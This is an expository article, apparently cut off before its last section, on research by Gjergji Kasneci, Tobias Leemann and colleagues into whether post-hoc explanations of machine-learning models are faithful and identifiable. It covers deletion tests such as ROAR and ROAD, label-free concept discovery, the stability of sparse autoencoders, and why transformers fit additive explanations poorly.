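# Gjergji Kasneci's work on the identifiability and faithfulness of post-hoc explanations

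## What a post-hoc explanation claims and how the claim is tested

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a machine-learning model's behaviour, computed after training without changing the model. Banks, hospitals and laboratories use models whose outputs depend on thousands or millions of learned numbers, and a person who inspects those numbers learns almost nothing about why a given input led to a given output. Researchers in explainable AI have built many methods that produce shorter accounts, such as a score for each input feature, a named pattern or a suggested change. But a short account of a complicated function can easily be wrong, and the reader usually cannot tell.

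Gjergji Kasneci has worked on this problem with a small group of co-authors. He joined the German credit bureau SCHUFA in 2014 and was its chief technology officer from 2017 to 2022, according to his staff page at the Technical University of Munich (TUM), *Prof. Dr. Gjergji Kasneci*. He also led a research group at the University of Tübingen from 2018 to 2023, and has been Professor of Responsible Data Science at TUM since 2023. Much of the credit for the papers belongs to Tobias Leemann, who is first author of the papers on attributions and recourse and joint first author, with Michael Kirchhof, of the paper on concepts. Kasneci is listed last on all three, the position computer scientists customarily give the senior researcher.

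### One rejected loan

Suppose a bank's neural network scores a loan application below the cutoff for approval. An attribution scores each feature's contribution to the output, for example −0.8 for debt, +0.3 for income and +0.1 for years in the current job. These scores are in log odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of repayment to the probability of default. Recourse is a change to the applicant's features that would turn the rejection into an approval, such as paying off 4,000 euros of debt. A concept explanation requires looking inside the network. The encoder, the network's first part, turns the application into a list of numbers called an embedding, and a concept is a direction in that embedding that a method proposes as representing some factor behind the data. That factor could be unsteady income, even if no field on the form records it.

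Concepts are most useful for images, where a single pixel means little. *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?* (Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2022) describes a standard image classifier that mistook a traffic light at night for a jack-o'-lantern. The explanation traced the error to the concept "darkness". Most jack-o'-lantern pictures have a dark background, and the network had learned this correlation.

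All of these are claims about the network, and they can be false. Suppose the network relies on the applicant's postcode, and people in that postcode also tend to carry more debt. An explanation that attributes the rejection to debt will satisfy the loan officer and probably the applicant. She pays off the debt and applies again, and the network rejects her again. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is the degree to which it reflects what the model computes. Their example is a judge who reads a model's forecast of reoffending together with an explanation and takes the explanation for the model's reasoning. In that case, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome.

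Fidelity, a measurable form of faithfulness, is how closely an explanation predicts the model's output when the input changes. The attribution above implies that setting the debt to zero should raise the log odds by 0.8. If they rise by only 0.1, the explanation is off by 0.7, and one can average such errors over many changes. Many attribution methods amount to fitting a surrogate, a simple model that approximates the complex one near a given input. The surrogate is usually additive, meaning its output is the sum of a separate contribution from each feature. This form does not suit every network. Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024) prove in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* that simple versions of the transformer, the architecture behind language models, cannot represent additive models except in trivial cases.

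Recovery is a stronger requirement than fidelity. If repayment depends on a weighted sum of the features, and the network has learned that sum, then an explanation with the recovery property returns the true weights. Recovery can fail if the network has learned something else, or if the surrogate is too simple to express what the network learned.

Identifiability is a guarantee that a method can return only the true answer, apart from harmless differences such as order and scale. An explanation can have high fidelity without this guarantee. Suppose one analyst searches the loan network's embedding and finds the directions "unsteady income" and "youth", while another finds two different blends of them. Both pairs describe the embedding equally well, and no test on the network's outputs can show which is right. Leemann and Kirchhof's theorems state conditions on the data, or on the process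 that generates the images, under which a method cannot return the blends. Recourse can also fail because a bank's human experts can overrule the model's score. Leemann, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Non-Adversarial Algorithmic Recourse*, therefore look for recourse that changes the true label as well as the model's output.

### Faithfulness as help in prediction

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) define a faithful explanation as one that helps an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. To measure this, they had 18 language models classify cases (patients with possible heart disease, employees who might quit) and explain each answer. Five other models then guessed the original model's answer to a similar case that differed in at most two features, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the gain in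 accuracy divided by the largest gain possible. If guesses are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the score is 9/30, or 30%.

Across 7,000 pairs of cases, the explanations closed between 11% and 37% of the gap, depending on the model. But about 5% to 15% of the explanations, also depending on the model, did harm by leaving all five predictors with the wrong guess. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car hit four men rather than swerve and kill four women, and its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, the model chose to swerve.

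Mayne and colleagues also substituted explanations from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. These scored 28% to 33%, compared with 30% to 36% for the models' own explanations. Most of the gain therefore comes from reasoning that any competent outside model could have supplied, and only two to four percentage points seem to depend on access to the model itself. That advantage is consistent across model families but small, so helping prediction looks like weaker evidence of faithfulness than the headline figure suggests.

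Other measures of faithfulness can conflict with one another. Suppose a network rejects anyone with a missed payment or with debt above some limit, and an applicant has both. The explanation "missed payment" is sufficient, because that fact alone leads to rejection, but it fails a test of comprehensiveness, because deleting the missed payment leaves the rejection in place. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that these two criteria, and a third based on squared prediction error, can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite order. The choice of criterion matters legally because lenders in the United States must tell a rejected applicant the principal reasons, and Shanklin and colleagues read the law as requiring reasons that reflect the actual basis of the model's decision.

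### The deletion test and what ROAD changed

The most common test of attributions removes parts of the input and records how the model's output changes. Suppose a classifier correctly labels a photograph "dog", and an attribution method scores every pixel. The tester replaces the highest-scoring tenth of the pixels with a neutral filling, runs the classifier on the altered picture, and records the probability of "dog". The tester then replaces the next tenth, and continues until no original pixel remains. The recorded probabilities form the deletion curve. If the classifier relied most on the top-ranked pixels, the curve drops steeply at the start, so a small area under it counts in the method's favour. An insertion curve starts from an empty or blurred picture and restores the pixels in the same order, so a large area is better.

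Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, still treat the two curves as the usual measure and train an attribution method directly on the area under them. Removing features in random order is a sensible control, and *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) uses the gap between the ranked and random curves as its measure.

The test has a known weakness: an image with many pixels greyed out looks unlike the training data, so the classifier's output may drop sharply because the input is unfamiliar, even if the missing pixels didn't matter. In 2019, Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed Remove and Retrain (ROAR), which removes the same share of pixels from the training images, trains a new classifier on them, and measures its accuracy. Retraining takes a lot of computation and also opens a loophole, which Rong, Leemann and colleagues measured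 in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022). Kasneci is the fourth of that paper's five authors.

Suppose the task is to tell whether an object lies in the left or the right half of a picture. A good attribution marks the object, and the test duly removes it. But the hole now sits exactly where the object was, and the retrained classifier can read the answer off the position of the hole. Accuracy stays high, and the good attribution gets a bad mark. Rong and colleagues write the effect as an identity between quantities of information. With C for the class, M for the mask of removed pixels and x′ for the filled-in picture,

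I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′).

The left side is the information about the class that remains in the altered picture, which is what the test measures. It ought to measure only I(C; x′ | M), the information in the surviving pixel values. I(C; M) is the information in the shape of the mask, which the subtracted term can cancel. But if the filling colour is fixed, anyone can reconstruct the mask from the picture, so the subtracted term falls to zero and the result includes all of the mask's information.

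The leak is large. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the team trained a classifier on the black-and-white masks alone, without any pixel values. It reached almost 80% accuracy with the masks of one attribution method, compared with 85% for a classifier trained on the full images.

Rong and colleagues make missing pixels hard to detect by setting each one to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with weight 1/6 for each direct neighbour and 1/12 for each diagonal one. Where neighbours are missing too, the equations form one system, which a computer solves quickly. They add a little random noise to keep a classifier from learning the pattern. They then ranked eight attribution methods under two removal orders, most relevant pixels first and least relevant first. A good method should do well in both. The table gives the rank correlation, where 1 means identical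 rankings and 0 means no relation.

| Rankings compared | Fixed filling | Neighbour average with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Most relevant first against least relevant first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most relevant first against least relevant first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With against without retraining, most relevant first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With against without retraining, least relevant first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

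Of the four variants of Integrated Gradients plotted, one ranked worst in one removal order and best in the other under the fixed filling. Under the new filling, it ranked first in both. The lower half of the table shows that retraining hardly changes the ranking with this filling, so it can be left out. The resulting procedure, Remove and Debias (ROAD), took 33 seconds for one attribution method, less than 1% of the 3,903 seconds ROAR took.

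Agreement between rankings does not show that they are correct, because two removal orders can share a bias. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) reports such a bias. Blurring finished attribution maps cannot add information about the model, yet it improved ROAD scores in 78 of 81 comparisons (76 of 81 with a different kind of smoothing). This alone does not prove a bias, since smoothing a noisy measurement often gives a better estimate without adding information. An experiment with random removal under ROAR gives stronger evidence. A retrained classifier still got 71% right after half of each bird photograph was removed as scattered random pixels, but only 28% when the missing half was one random rectangle. Neither mask contains information about the model, so the test rewards compact holes whether or not they reflect what the model uses. ROAD's filling may even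 strengthen this preference, because neighbours can restore an isolated pixel but not the middle of a large gap. ROAD fixed the leak it was designed to fix, but a good ROAD score is still only partial evidence of faithfulness.

### What users' trust can show

Asking the people who use explanations does not seem to avoid these technicalities. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann et al., 2022), a survey that Kasneci co-wrote, covers 97 papers with user studies. Explanations fairly reliably make people feel they understand a model, but the results are mixed when experimenters test that understanding, for instance by having participants predict the model's output. About half of the papers that compared explanations with none, or with random placebo explanations, found a gain in trust, and the other half could not confirm one.

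How well people think they understand a model can differ in either direction from how well they do when tested. In one of the surveyed studies, participants rated their own understanding lower once they had to apply it, an effect psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. In another, access to the model's workings improved participants' test results without making them feel better informed. In a further study, people who had explanations were worse at spotting the model's wrong predictions.

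Even a uniform rise in trust would be weak evidence of faithfulness. The rejected applicant sees one decision and one explanation. If the bank gave her an explanation of a different network that had also rejected her, she could not tell, and her trust would be the same. Removing features and observing the output could reveal the switch. A faithful explanation of a bad model should also lower trust. An applicant who learns that her postcode decided the outcome has good reason to trust the bank less.

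### The case for imperfect explanations

Some critics conclude that post-hoc explanations are unfit for serious use. Cynthia Rudin objects that they only approximate the model, and later theoretical work has shown that widely used attribution methods can do no better than random guessing at inferring a model's behaviour. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) accepts much of this criticism but defends using the methods in science. Oh argues that scientists have always worked with simplified models that are false in known ways, and that explanations can be useful in the same way if their users state where they are inaccurate ("bounded factivity") and test what they suggest empirically. Knowledge then comes from the interaction of model, explanation, expert judgement and experiment ("mediated understanding"), and does not require anyone to understand the model completely.

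Oh's example is a study of pancreatic tissue in type 2 diabetes. Researchers trained networks to recognise the disease in stained tissue sections, then applied attribution methods to the networks. The best network relied more on alpha cells, delta cells and nerve structures than on the insulin-producing beta cells, which are central to the usual account. The explanations also highlighted fat cells near the hormone-producing islets. The researchers then measured the distance from the fat cells to the islets in micrometres and tested whether it was associated with diabetes, controlling for age, sex and body mass index. The fat cells were significantly closer to the islets in diabetic patients.

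The argument holds for this case because the final check did not use the network. The measured distance supports the finding whether or not the attribution was faithful, and an unfaithful attribution could have prompted the same measurement by luck. The rejected applicant, however, is asking about the network itself, and a fact about borrowers in general does not answer her question. Oh limits the defence to supervised models in scientific research, bases it on this single case study, and does not say how to measure whether an explanation stays within its stated bounds.

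## Finding concepts in a trained model without labels

A concept explanation needs a list of concepts. People can supply one by labelling thousands of images, but that is expensive, and nobody knows in advance which concepts a given model uses. Many methods therefore search the model's embedding without labels. In their paper on concepts, Leemann and colleagues proved four theorems about when such a search must return the factors that generated the images. Each theorem covers a different search method and needs a different assumption.

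### What counts as success

Suppose a picture of a bird depends on K numbers, such as wingspan and beak length, called components and written together as z. An unknown process g turns them into an image x = g(z), and the trained encoder turns the image into an embedding e, which also has K numbers. All four theorems assume that the embedding stores the components linearly, so that e = Dz for some invertible matrix D. In practice, D usually mixes the components. For example, the first number in the embedding may be wingspan plus beak length, and the second wingspan minus beak length.

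A discovery method returns a matrix M, each row of which is a concept. Multiplying M by the embedding gives the image's concept scores. The method succeeds if

Me = PSz

for every possible z, where S rescales the components and P changes their order. The first concept may turn out to be beak length in odd units, but it may not contain any wingspan. The analyst sees e and knows neither z nor D. Every invertible M describes the embedding completely, so the analyst needs some further clue to pick out the right one.

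### Clues in the statistics: PCA and ICA

Most users would try principal component analysis (PCA) first. It finds perpendicular directions in the embedding along which the scores are uncorrelated. These directions match the true components if the components are uncorrelated, their variances all differ, and the encoder represents them in perpendicular directions. The variances matter because, for two uncorrelated components z1 and z2, the covariance of z1 + z2 and z1 − z2 equals the variance of z1 minus the variance of z2. If the variances are equal, the sum and difference are also uncorrelated, and PCA may return them instead of the components. Leemann and colleagues think encoders are unlikely to represent the components in perpendicular directions in practice, even when the components are uncorrelated.

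Independent component analysis (ICA) can recover components whose directions meet at any angle, but the components must be fully independent, so that knowing one gives no information about the others, and at most one may have a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution. If z1 and z2 are independent Gaussian components with equal variance, the blends (z1 + z2)/√2 and (z1 − z2)/√2 are also independent and Gaussian. A scatter plot of z1 against z2 is a round cloud that looks the same after a 45-degree turn, so independence does not distinguish the components from the blends. If z1 and z2 were instead spread evenly between −1 and 1, the cloud would be a square, which looks different after the same turn. The blends would no longer be independent, because the second must be zero when the first takes its largest value.

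Real components often meet neither requirement. The colours of a bird's wings and head are correlated, as are jack-o'-lanterns and darkness. Many image generators are also designed to use Gaussian-distributed embeddings.

### Clues in the pixels: DMA and IMA

Leemann and colleagues' own two methods use information about which pixels each component affects, not how often components occur together. A slightly longer beak changes the pixels around the beak, and a slightly larger wingspan changes pixels at the wing tips. The Jacobian of g is the table of these effects, with a row for each pixel and a column for each component. Each entry is a derivative, the rate at which that pixel changes with that component. The process has "disjoint mechanisms" if no pixel within an image responds to more than one component. The pixels each component affects may differ from one image to the next.

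The analyst cannot compute this table because g is unknown. But standard software can compute the encoder's own Jacobian J, which has a row for each number in the embedding and a column for each pixel. The two tables correspond if the encoder is "faithful", a term that here describes a model rather than an explanation. A faithful encoder satisfies e = Dz, and its output stays the same under any small change to the pixels that no change in the components could produce.

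An encoder can violate this second requirement even if it scores every real image correctly. Suppose pixels 3 and 4 are always equal in real images. An encoder could add their difference to its wingspan score without changing the score of any real image, but the score's gradient would then include two pixels unrelated to wingspan. Trained classifiers probably violate the requirement to some degree, since tiny perturbations that don't change a picture's content can change their output.

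Disjoint mechanism analysis (DMA) looks for an M such that the rows of MJ have no pixels in common. If g has disjoint mechanisms and the encoder is faithful, any such M satisfies Me = PSz, whatever the distribution of the components. A row that blends two components covers the pixels of both. Since M is invertible, some other row must also contain one of those two components, and the two rows then overlap. To find M, DMA minimises

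L(M) = average over images of ‖AAᵀ − I‖²,

where A is MJ with every entry replaced by its absolute value and every row scaled to length 1, I is the identity matrix, and the double bars with the square stand for the sum of squared entries. Off the diagonal, AAᵀ contains the overlap between each pair of concepts, so the loss is zero exactly when no two concepts share a pixel.

Independent mechanism analysis (IMA) allows overlap, provided the columns of g's Jacobian are perpendicular. For example, one component could brighten two pixels equally while another brightens the first and darkens the second by the same amount. The loss is the same except that the entries keep their signs. IMA covers more image-generating processes, but a wrong answer can also pass the test more easily.

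A case with four pixels shows the difference. Component 1 sets pixels 1 and 2, component 2 sets pixels 3 and 4 equally strongly, and the encoder returns their sum and their difference, so D = [[1, 1], [1, −1]]. The rows of the encoder's Jacobian are

(0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5).

The dot product of the two rows is 0.25 + 0.25 − 0.25 − 0.25 = 0. They are perpendicular, so the IMA loss is zero and IMA may return the blends unchanged. The DMA loss is 2, because DMA ignores signs and both rows cover all four pixels. Replacing the rows with half their sum, (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0), and half their difference, (0, 0, 0.5, 0.5), brings the DMA loss to zero and separates the components.

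IMA needs a second image to rule out the blends. Suppose component 2 affects its pixels twice as strongly in that image. The encoder must still return the same sum and difference, so its sensitivity to pixels 3 and 4 halves, and the rows become (0.5, 0.5, 0.25, 0.25) and (0.5, 0.5, −0.25, −0.25). Their dot product is 0.375, so the blends fail the test. The theorem for IMA therefore has an extra condition, called "non-equal magnitude ratios", which requires the strength of every component's effect to change by a different factor between some two images. Leemann and colleagues give the example of a sky with the components "left sky" and "right sky". If the two always act equally strongly, IMA could just as well return "upper sky" and "lower sky".

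### Tests with known components

The experiments use the DCI score (for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness), which runs from 0 to 1. To compute it, the experimenter trains models to predict each true component from the concept scores and records how much each concept contributes to each prediction. A concept that helps to predict only one component gets 1, and a concept that helps equally with all of them gets 0.

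Tests on two artificial datasets confirm the theory. FourBars has three bars that change from black to white and a fourth that moves up and down. The components affect separate pixels but always with equal strength, so DMA should succeed and IMA should fail. In ColorBar, a single bar changes colour, width and height, so IMA should succeed and DMA should fail. Leemann and colleagues report scores of 1.00 for DMA and 0.24 for IMA on FourBars, and 1.00 for IMA and 0.26 for DMA on ColorBar. However, they calculated the encoders from the formulas for g, so these tests provide little evidence about trained encoders.

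The team ran a harder test on Shapes3D, a standard set of computer-drawn scenes with six components. They resampled it so that two components tended to take similar values, and trained four types of variational autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them. All four types are meant to learn a separate axis in the embedding for each component, but they are known to fail when components are correlated. In a separate experiment, the team trained a classifier to sort the scenes into eight classes. The table shows some of the scores.

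| Encoder and correlated components | Encoder's own axes | PCA | ICA | IMA | DMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BetaVAE, floor and background colour | 0.497 | 0.263 | 0.574 | 0.617 | 0.641 |
| FactorVAE, orientation and size | 0.712 | 0.556 | 0.340 | 0.595 | 0.556 |
| Classifier, no correlation | 0.286 | 0.343 | 0.652 | 0.266 | 0.369 |
| Classifier, moderate correlation | 0.247 | 0.373 | 0.311 | 0.333 | 0.392 |
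| Classifier, strong correlation | 0.238 | 0.238 | 0.409 | 0.295 | 0.435 |

DMA scored best in 11 of the 12 combinations of autoencoder and correlated pair. Its largest gain, 29% over the encoder's own axes, is in the BetaVAE row. In seven of the eleven, the gain was 10% or less. Small gains can still matter, because the score covers all six components and the encoder had already separated most of them. On the two correlated colours alone, BetaVAE's score rose from 0.579 to 0.868. The exception was FactorVAE with correlated orientation and size. Its own axes were already good and every method made them worse, which a user without labels could not have known.

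DMA and IMA also outperformed BetaVAE's own axes when the components were Gaussian, by an average of 0.145 at correlations up to 0.85. At higher correlations the advantage disappeared, perhaps because the encoder had merged the two components into one.

The classifier results suggest that choosing a method is harder than the theorems imply. ICA beats DMA by 0.28 when the concepts are uncorrelated. DMA wins when they are correlated, but by at most 0.10 over ICA at the levels tested, and by only 0.02 over PCA at the moderate level. So a user who wrongly assumes correlation loses more than one who wrongly assumes independence. The user can partly check the independence assumption by testing whether the concepts ICA finds are independent, but this test can't detect Gaussian blends, since they are independent too.

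### Real photographs and violated assumptions

The appendix reports a test on photographs of a moving robot arm, again with known components, where the advantage largely disappears. The encoders' own axes scored best in five of twelve cases, IMA in four and DMA in three, and no score exceeded 0.39. Leemann and colleagues attribute this to the encoders, which reproduced the arm and the object only as blurs and so may never have stored the relevant components. That seems plausible. If so, a discovery method can do little with a poor embedding but will still return concepts.

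For a more realistic model, the team trained a classifier on 5,994 photographs of 200 bird species and extracted 30 concepts from its 512-dimensional embedding. The first DMA concept ranges from black birds to white birds. The team could not compute a DCI score because the true components of these photographs are unknown. Instead, they compared each concept with 312 attributes that people had annotated, such as wing colour and beak shape, and recorded its rank correlation with the best match. The average correlation was 0.559 for DMA, 0.545 for ConceptSHAP (an earlier method without guarantees), 0.440 for PCA and 0.390 for ICA.

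These numbers are weak evidence of recovery. Almost any direction will correlate with at least one of the 312 attributes, and PCA and ICA did not do much better than random directions. A good match also shows only that a concept resembles something people chose to annotate, which is closer to showing plausibility than identifiability. Leemann and colleagues call the evaluation an initial attempt at measurement.

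They also acknowledge that most real images satisfy disjoint or independent mechanisms only roughly, and that the quality of the concepts depends on how closely they do. A change in lighting, for instance, affects nearly every pixel. To test robustness, they altered FourBars so that both methods could solve it, then added noise to the encoder's gradients. Both methods scored above 0.9 without noise and declined as the noise increased, with IMA always slightly below DMA. The test covers only noisy gradients, which are a different violation from components that share pixels.

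Shapes3D is a partial test of the other assumptions, because DMA helped even though the dataset meets the DMA and IMA conditions only approximately. The requirement that concepts be encoded linearly seems harder to relax. In one of the autoencoders, no method could separate shape from size, most likely because the encoder had stored them non-linearly.

### Sparse autoencoders and stable concepts

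Much recent work on unlabelled concepts deals with language models and uses sparse autoencoders instead of the matrix M. M can hold at most as many separate concepts as the embedding has dimensions, and a language model presumably distinguishes far more topics than that. A sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary of many thousands of directions and describes each embedding as a weighted sum of a few of them. The weights form the embedding's code. Training makes this reconstruction as accurate as possible, and researchers interpret the directions, usually called features, as concepts.

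In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on the same data in the same order, varying only the random starting weights. They matched the features of two runs one to one and counted a pair as shared if its directions were similar enough in both the encoder and the decoder. The runs shared 42% of their features for Pythia 160M, a small language model, and 30% for Llama 3 8B with a dictionary of 131,000 features. Many unshared features were easy to interpret. For example, one responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and the other run had no similar feature. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the embedding and should not be treated as the list of features the model truly uses.

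Accurate reconstruction does not solve this problem. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared autoencoders trained on small samples with one trained on 500 million tokens. At 5 million tokens, reconstruction was already close to the reference, but only 2% of the features strictly matched in one typical setting. At 50 million tokens, 29% did. They also prove that features converge with more data only if one assumes identifiability separately. They cite Gerasimov and colleagues, who found that the unstable features cluster in small subspaces that recur from run to run. If so, part of the instability is the old problem of blends, in which two runs recover the same plane but with different axes.

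In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) call an autoencoder identifiable if two independent training runs, given unlimited data, yield nearly the same dictionary and codes, apart from order and sign. The codes need their own requirement because a fixed dictionary can describe one embedding in several ways. For example, with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the point (2, 1) is twice the first plus the second, but also the first plus the third. Both codes use two directions, yet they give different explanations. Nelson and colleagues prove that the codes are nearly unique if reconstruction is accurate, directions that occur together are close to perpendicular, and the data contain enough different combinations.

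Their modified autoencoders reach this goal on artificial data, where the overlap between the concepts that two runs activate rose from 0.11 to nearly 1. On Pythia 160M, overlap rose from 0.40 to 0.63 after they allowed negative weights. But the version with the most accurate reconstruction had the lowest overlap, 0.38. Higher fidelity can therefore come with lower identifiability, even in a method designed to improve identifiability.

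This definition is weaker than Me = PSz, as Nelson and colleagues acknowledge. They chose it because anyone can measure agreement between runs on a real model, even when the true components are unknown. If a method always recovers the true components, its runs must agree, so disagreement proves that at least one run is wrong. Agreement doesn't prove that the runs are right, because a method can make the same mistake every time. For example, PCA on a given embedding always returns the same directions (unless variances tie), but on BetaVAE's embedding in Shapes3D those directions scored only 0.263.

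In practice, agreement between runs may still be a sign that a method has found the true directions. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, generated artificial embeddings from known dictionaries and found that methods whose runs agreed more also recovered the dictionaries more accurately, with a correlation of 0.90 for the directions and 0.99 for the codes. In the same experiment, a common type of autoencoder matched the true directions with an average similarity of 0.98 when there were about 3,000 of them, but only 0.18 when there were 12,000. Choi and colleagues avoid this drop by optimising the code for each input separately. However, all their artificial data were sparse sums of fixed directions, and it's an open question how well the correlation carries over to a language model whose embeddings are not.

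In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) take the more optimistic view that embeddings are sparse sums of "atomic" features. They prove that if these sums are exact, the features' directions are distinct enough, and the data contain a rich enough set of combinations, no other dictionary can be as economical. One with fewer directions would need to combine at least twice as many of them as the atomic dictionary does for some inputs. The theory also predicts that a small dictionary should contain the most common features and that larger ones should keep them. In two embedding models, about 70% of the features in dictionaries of roughly 4,000 had matches in dictionaries of all five larger sizes, up to 131,072.

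This fits with Paulo and Belrose's results better than it first appears, since they too found more agreement in smaller dictionaries. But persistence across sizes is again a form of stability, and the uniqueness theorem holds only if the atomic features exist. Peng and colleagues also note that no dictionary can separate two features that always occur together. DMA seems to have reached this limit on Shapes3D once the correlation passed 0.85.

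## Scoring the words a transformer reads

Attributions for language models usually give each token (a word or piece of a word) one score. In a film review that a classifier labels positive, "perfect" might get +1.5 and "bad" −1, which suggests that the output is the sum of these scores. In their 2025 paper on attention, published in Transactions on Machine Learning Research, Leemann and colleagues argue that transformers do not add words up this way and that a faithful explanation needs two scores per token.

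### LIME, SHAP and attention

The two best-known methods of this kind are LIME and SHAP. LIME repeatedly deletes random words from the text, records the model's output for each shortened text, and fits a linear model to the results. A word's score is its weight in that linear model. SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. In principle, it adds the words to an empty text in every possible order and gives each word the average change in output that it causes. The scores then sum to the difference between the output for the full text and the output for the empty one. There are too many orders to try, so software samples them. Both methods approximate the classifier with an additive surrogate, and if the classifier is itself additive, methods like these can recover its true weights.

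A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers and then mixes these lists in a step called attention. For a given token, it computes a score for every token in the text. The softmax function takes the exponential of each score and divides by the total, which yields positive weights that sum to 1. Attention uses these weights to average the tokens' "value vectors", and a feed-forward network then processes the average. To classify a text, the model uses the result at a single token, the first in BERT and the last in GPT-2.

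In *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024) worked out mathematically what LIME and gradient methods return for a one-layer attention classifier. They concluded that these methods are more informative than using the attention weights as the explanation. Attention weights are never negative, so they cannot show whether a word counted for or against the outcome. In one review, "popular" had the largest attention weight, but no other method ranked it first.

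### Why an average does not add up

Take a text that consists of "perfect" repeated k times, and a transformer without information about word positions. All k tokens have the same value vector v and the same attention score, so each gets the weight 1/k. Their average is

k × (1/k) × v = v.

The feed-forward network gets the same input at every length, so its output is the same. An additive model, however, must add the weight of "perfect" each time the word is repeated, so the two can agree only if that weight is zero. Extra layers don't help, because the first layer's outputs are also identical at every position and length, so the same argument applies to the next layer. This rules out all additive models except constants and those that depend only on the first token.

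*Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (2024) contains a related proof that attention without position information preserves only the proportions of the tokens. Such a model cannot distinguish "10" from "1100", even though the second sequence has twice as many of each token.

Leemann and colleagues also give an example from a trained four-layer BERT, which scored "perfect" at 2.5, "perfect perfect" at 2.5, "worst" at −2.6 and "worst perfect" at 0.0. An additive model can't match these scores, even if it gives a word different weights in different positions. The first two scores imply that "perfect" adds nothing in second place, so "worst perfect" should score −2.6. The paper's table adds the weights for the opposite word order and gets 2.6, but the contradiction is just as large. The average of the scores for "perfect" and "worst" is −0.05, very close to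 what BERT returned for "worst perfect".

### What the start token changes

The proof leaves out the position information that BERT and GPT-2 both use, and it treats the special start token at the beginning of every BERT input like any other word. The theorem is still true as stated, since it requires agreement on every possible sequence, including one made only of "perfect". But in normal use BERT never receives that sequence. Its inputs contain exactly one start token, so the length of the text can be worked out from that token's share of the average.

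A short calculation shows how a transformer could use this. Let the value vector of each word be (w, 0), where w is the word's additive weight, and let the start token's be (0, 1). With equal attention, k words and the start token average to

((w₁ + … + wₖ)/(k + 1), 1/(k + 1)).

The first number divided by the second is the additive sum w₁ + … + wₖ. If "perfect" has weight 1.5, one copy gives (0.75, 0.5), a ratio of 1.5, and two copies give (1, 0.333), a ratio of 3. A feed-forward network has no built-in division operation, but a wide enough one can approximate the ratio as closely as needed for texts up to a fixed length.

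Earlier papers describe the components of this calculation. *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (2023) uses a start token and equal attention to produce 1/t at position t, from which a sufficiently wide feed-forward layer recovers t. *Counting in Small Transformers* (2024) shows that, with a start token, a single hidden neuron can extract how often a word occurs. GPT-2 can also get the sum another way, because its last token carries its own position k, and multiplying the average by k gives the sum.

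Leemann and colleagues concede in an appendix that position information could in theory reveal the length, but they argue that the feed-forward layer would have to undo the softmax for every possible sequence. With about 30,000 tokens to choose from and texts of up to 1,024 tokens, there are vastly more possible sequences than the 3,072 hidden units in each of BERT's feed-forward layers. In the calculation above, however, the layer only has to compute one smooth function of the two numbers it receives, whichever sequence they came from, so it doesn't have to store an answer for each sequence.

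The true requirement seems much lower. Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *When Can Transformers Count to n?*, prove that a standard feed-forward layer can invert 1/x precisely enough to tell counts apart only if its width grows in proportion to the text length. Dividing one number by another is somewhat harder than inverting one, so their result is only a guide. Still, proportional growth is much slower than exponential growth, and it does not look prohibitive for texts of 30 words. The proof therefore does not establish that BERT, as people use it, cannot represent an additive model.

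### What the networks learned

A network may be able to represent a function and still not learn it. To test learning, Leemann and colleagues generated texts from ten words with fixed weights, such as 1.5 for "perfect", −1 for "bad" and 0 for "movie". Each text had 15 words on average and at most 30. The sum of the weights gave the log odds of a positive label, and they drew the label at random with the corresponding probability. They trained BERT, DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT) and GPT-2 on these texts and tested them on repetitions of "perfect", where the log odds should rise by 1.5 with each repetition. Ordinary fully connected networks came close to this line. The transformers' outputs stayed almost constant as the text grew, whatever the number of layers.

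These transformers had position information, and BERT had its start token, so the result is evidence about learning that the proof alone cannot give. That evidence is limited because "perfect" makes up only one word in twenty of the training texts, so a text consisting of that word ten times almost never occurs among them, and because the training was short (five rounds of 5,000 texts). Different training can give different results. In *Language Models Need Inductive Biases to Count Inductively* (2024), adding a start token fixed severe counting failures at the lengths seen in training but helped less at greater lengths.

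If the output stays at 2.5 however often "perfect" appears, and an empty text scores zero, SHAP must divide 2.5 equally among the copies. One copy gets 2.5, two get 1.25 each and five get 0.5 each, although the true weight in the data is always 1.5. Leemann and colleagues found this pattern in BERT and GPT-2, with scores too high for short texts and too low for long ones. SHAP divides the output correctly, but its scores can't be used to recover the rule behind the data.

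### A value and an importance for each word

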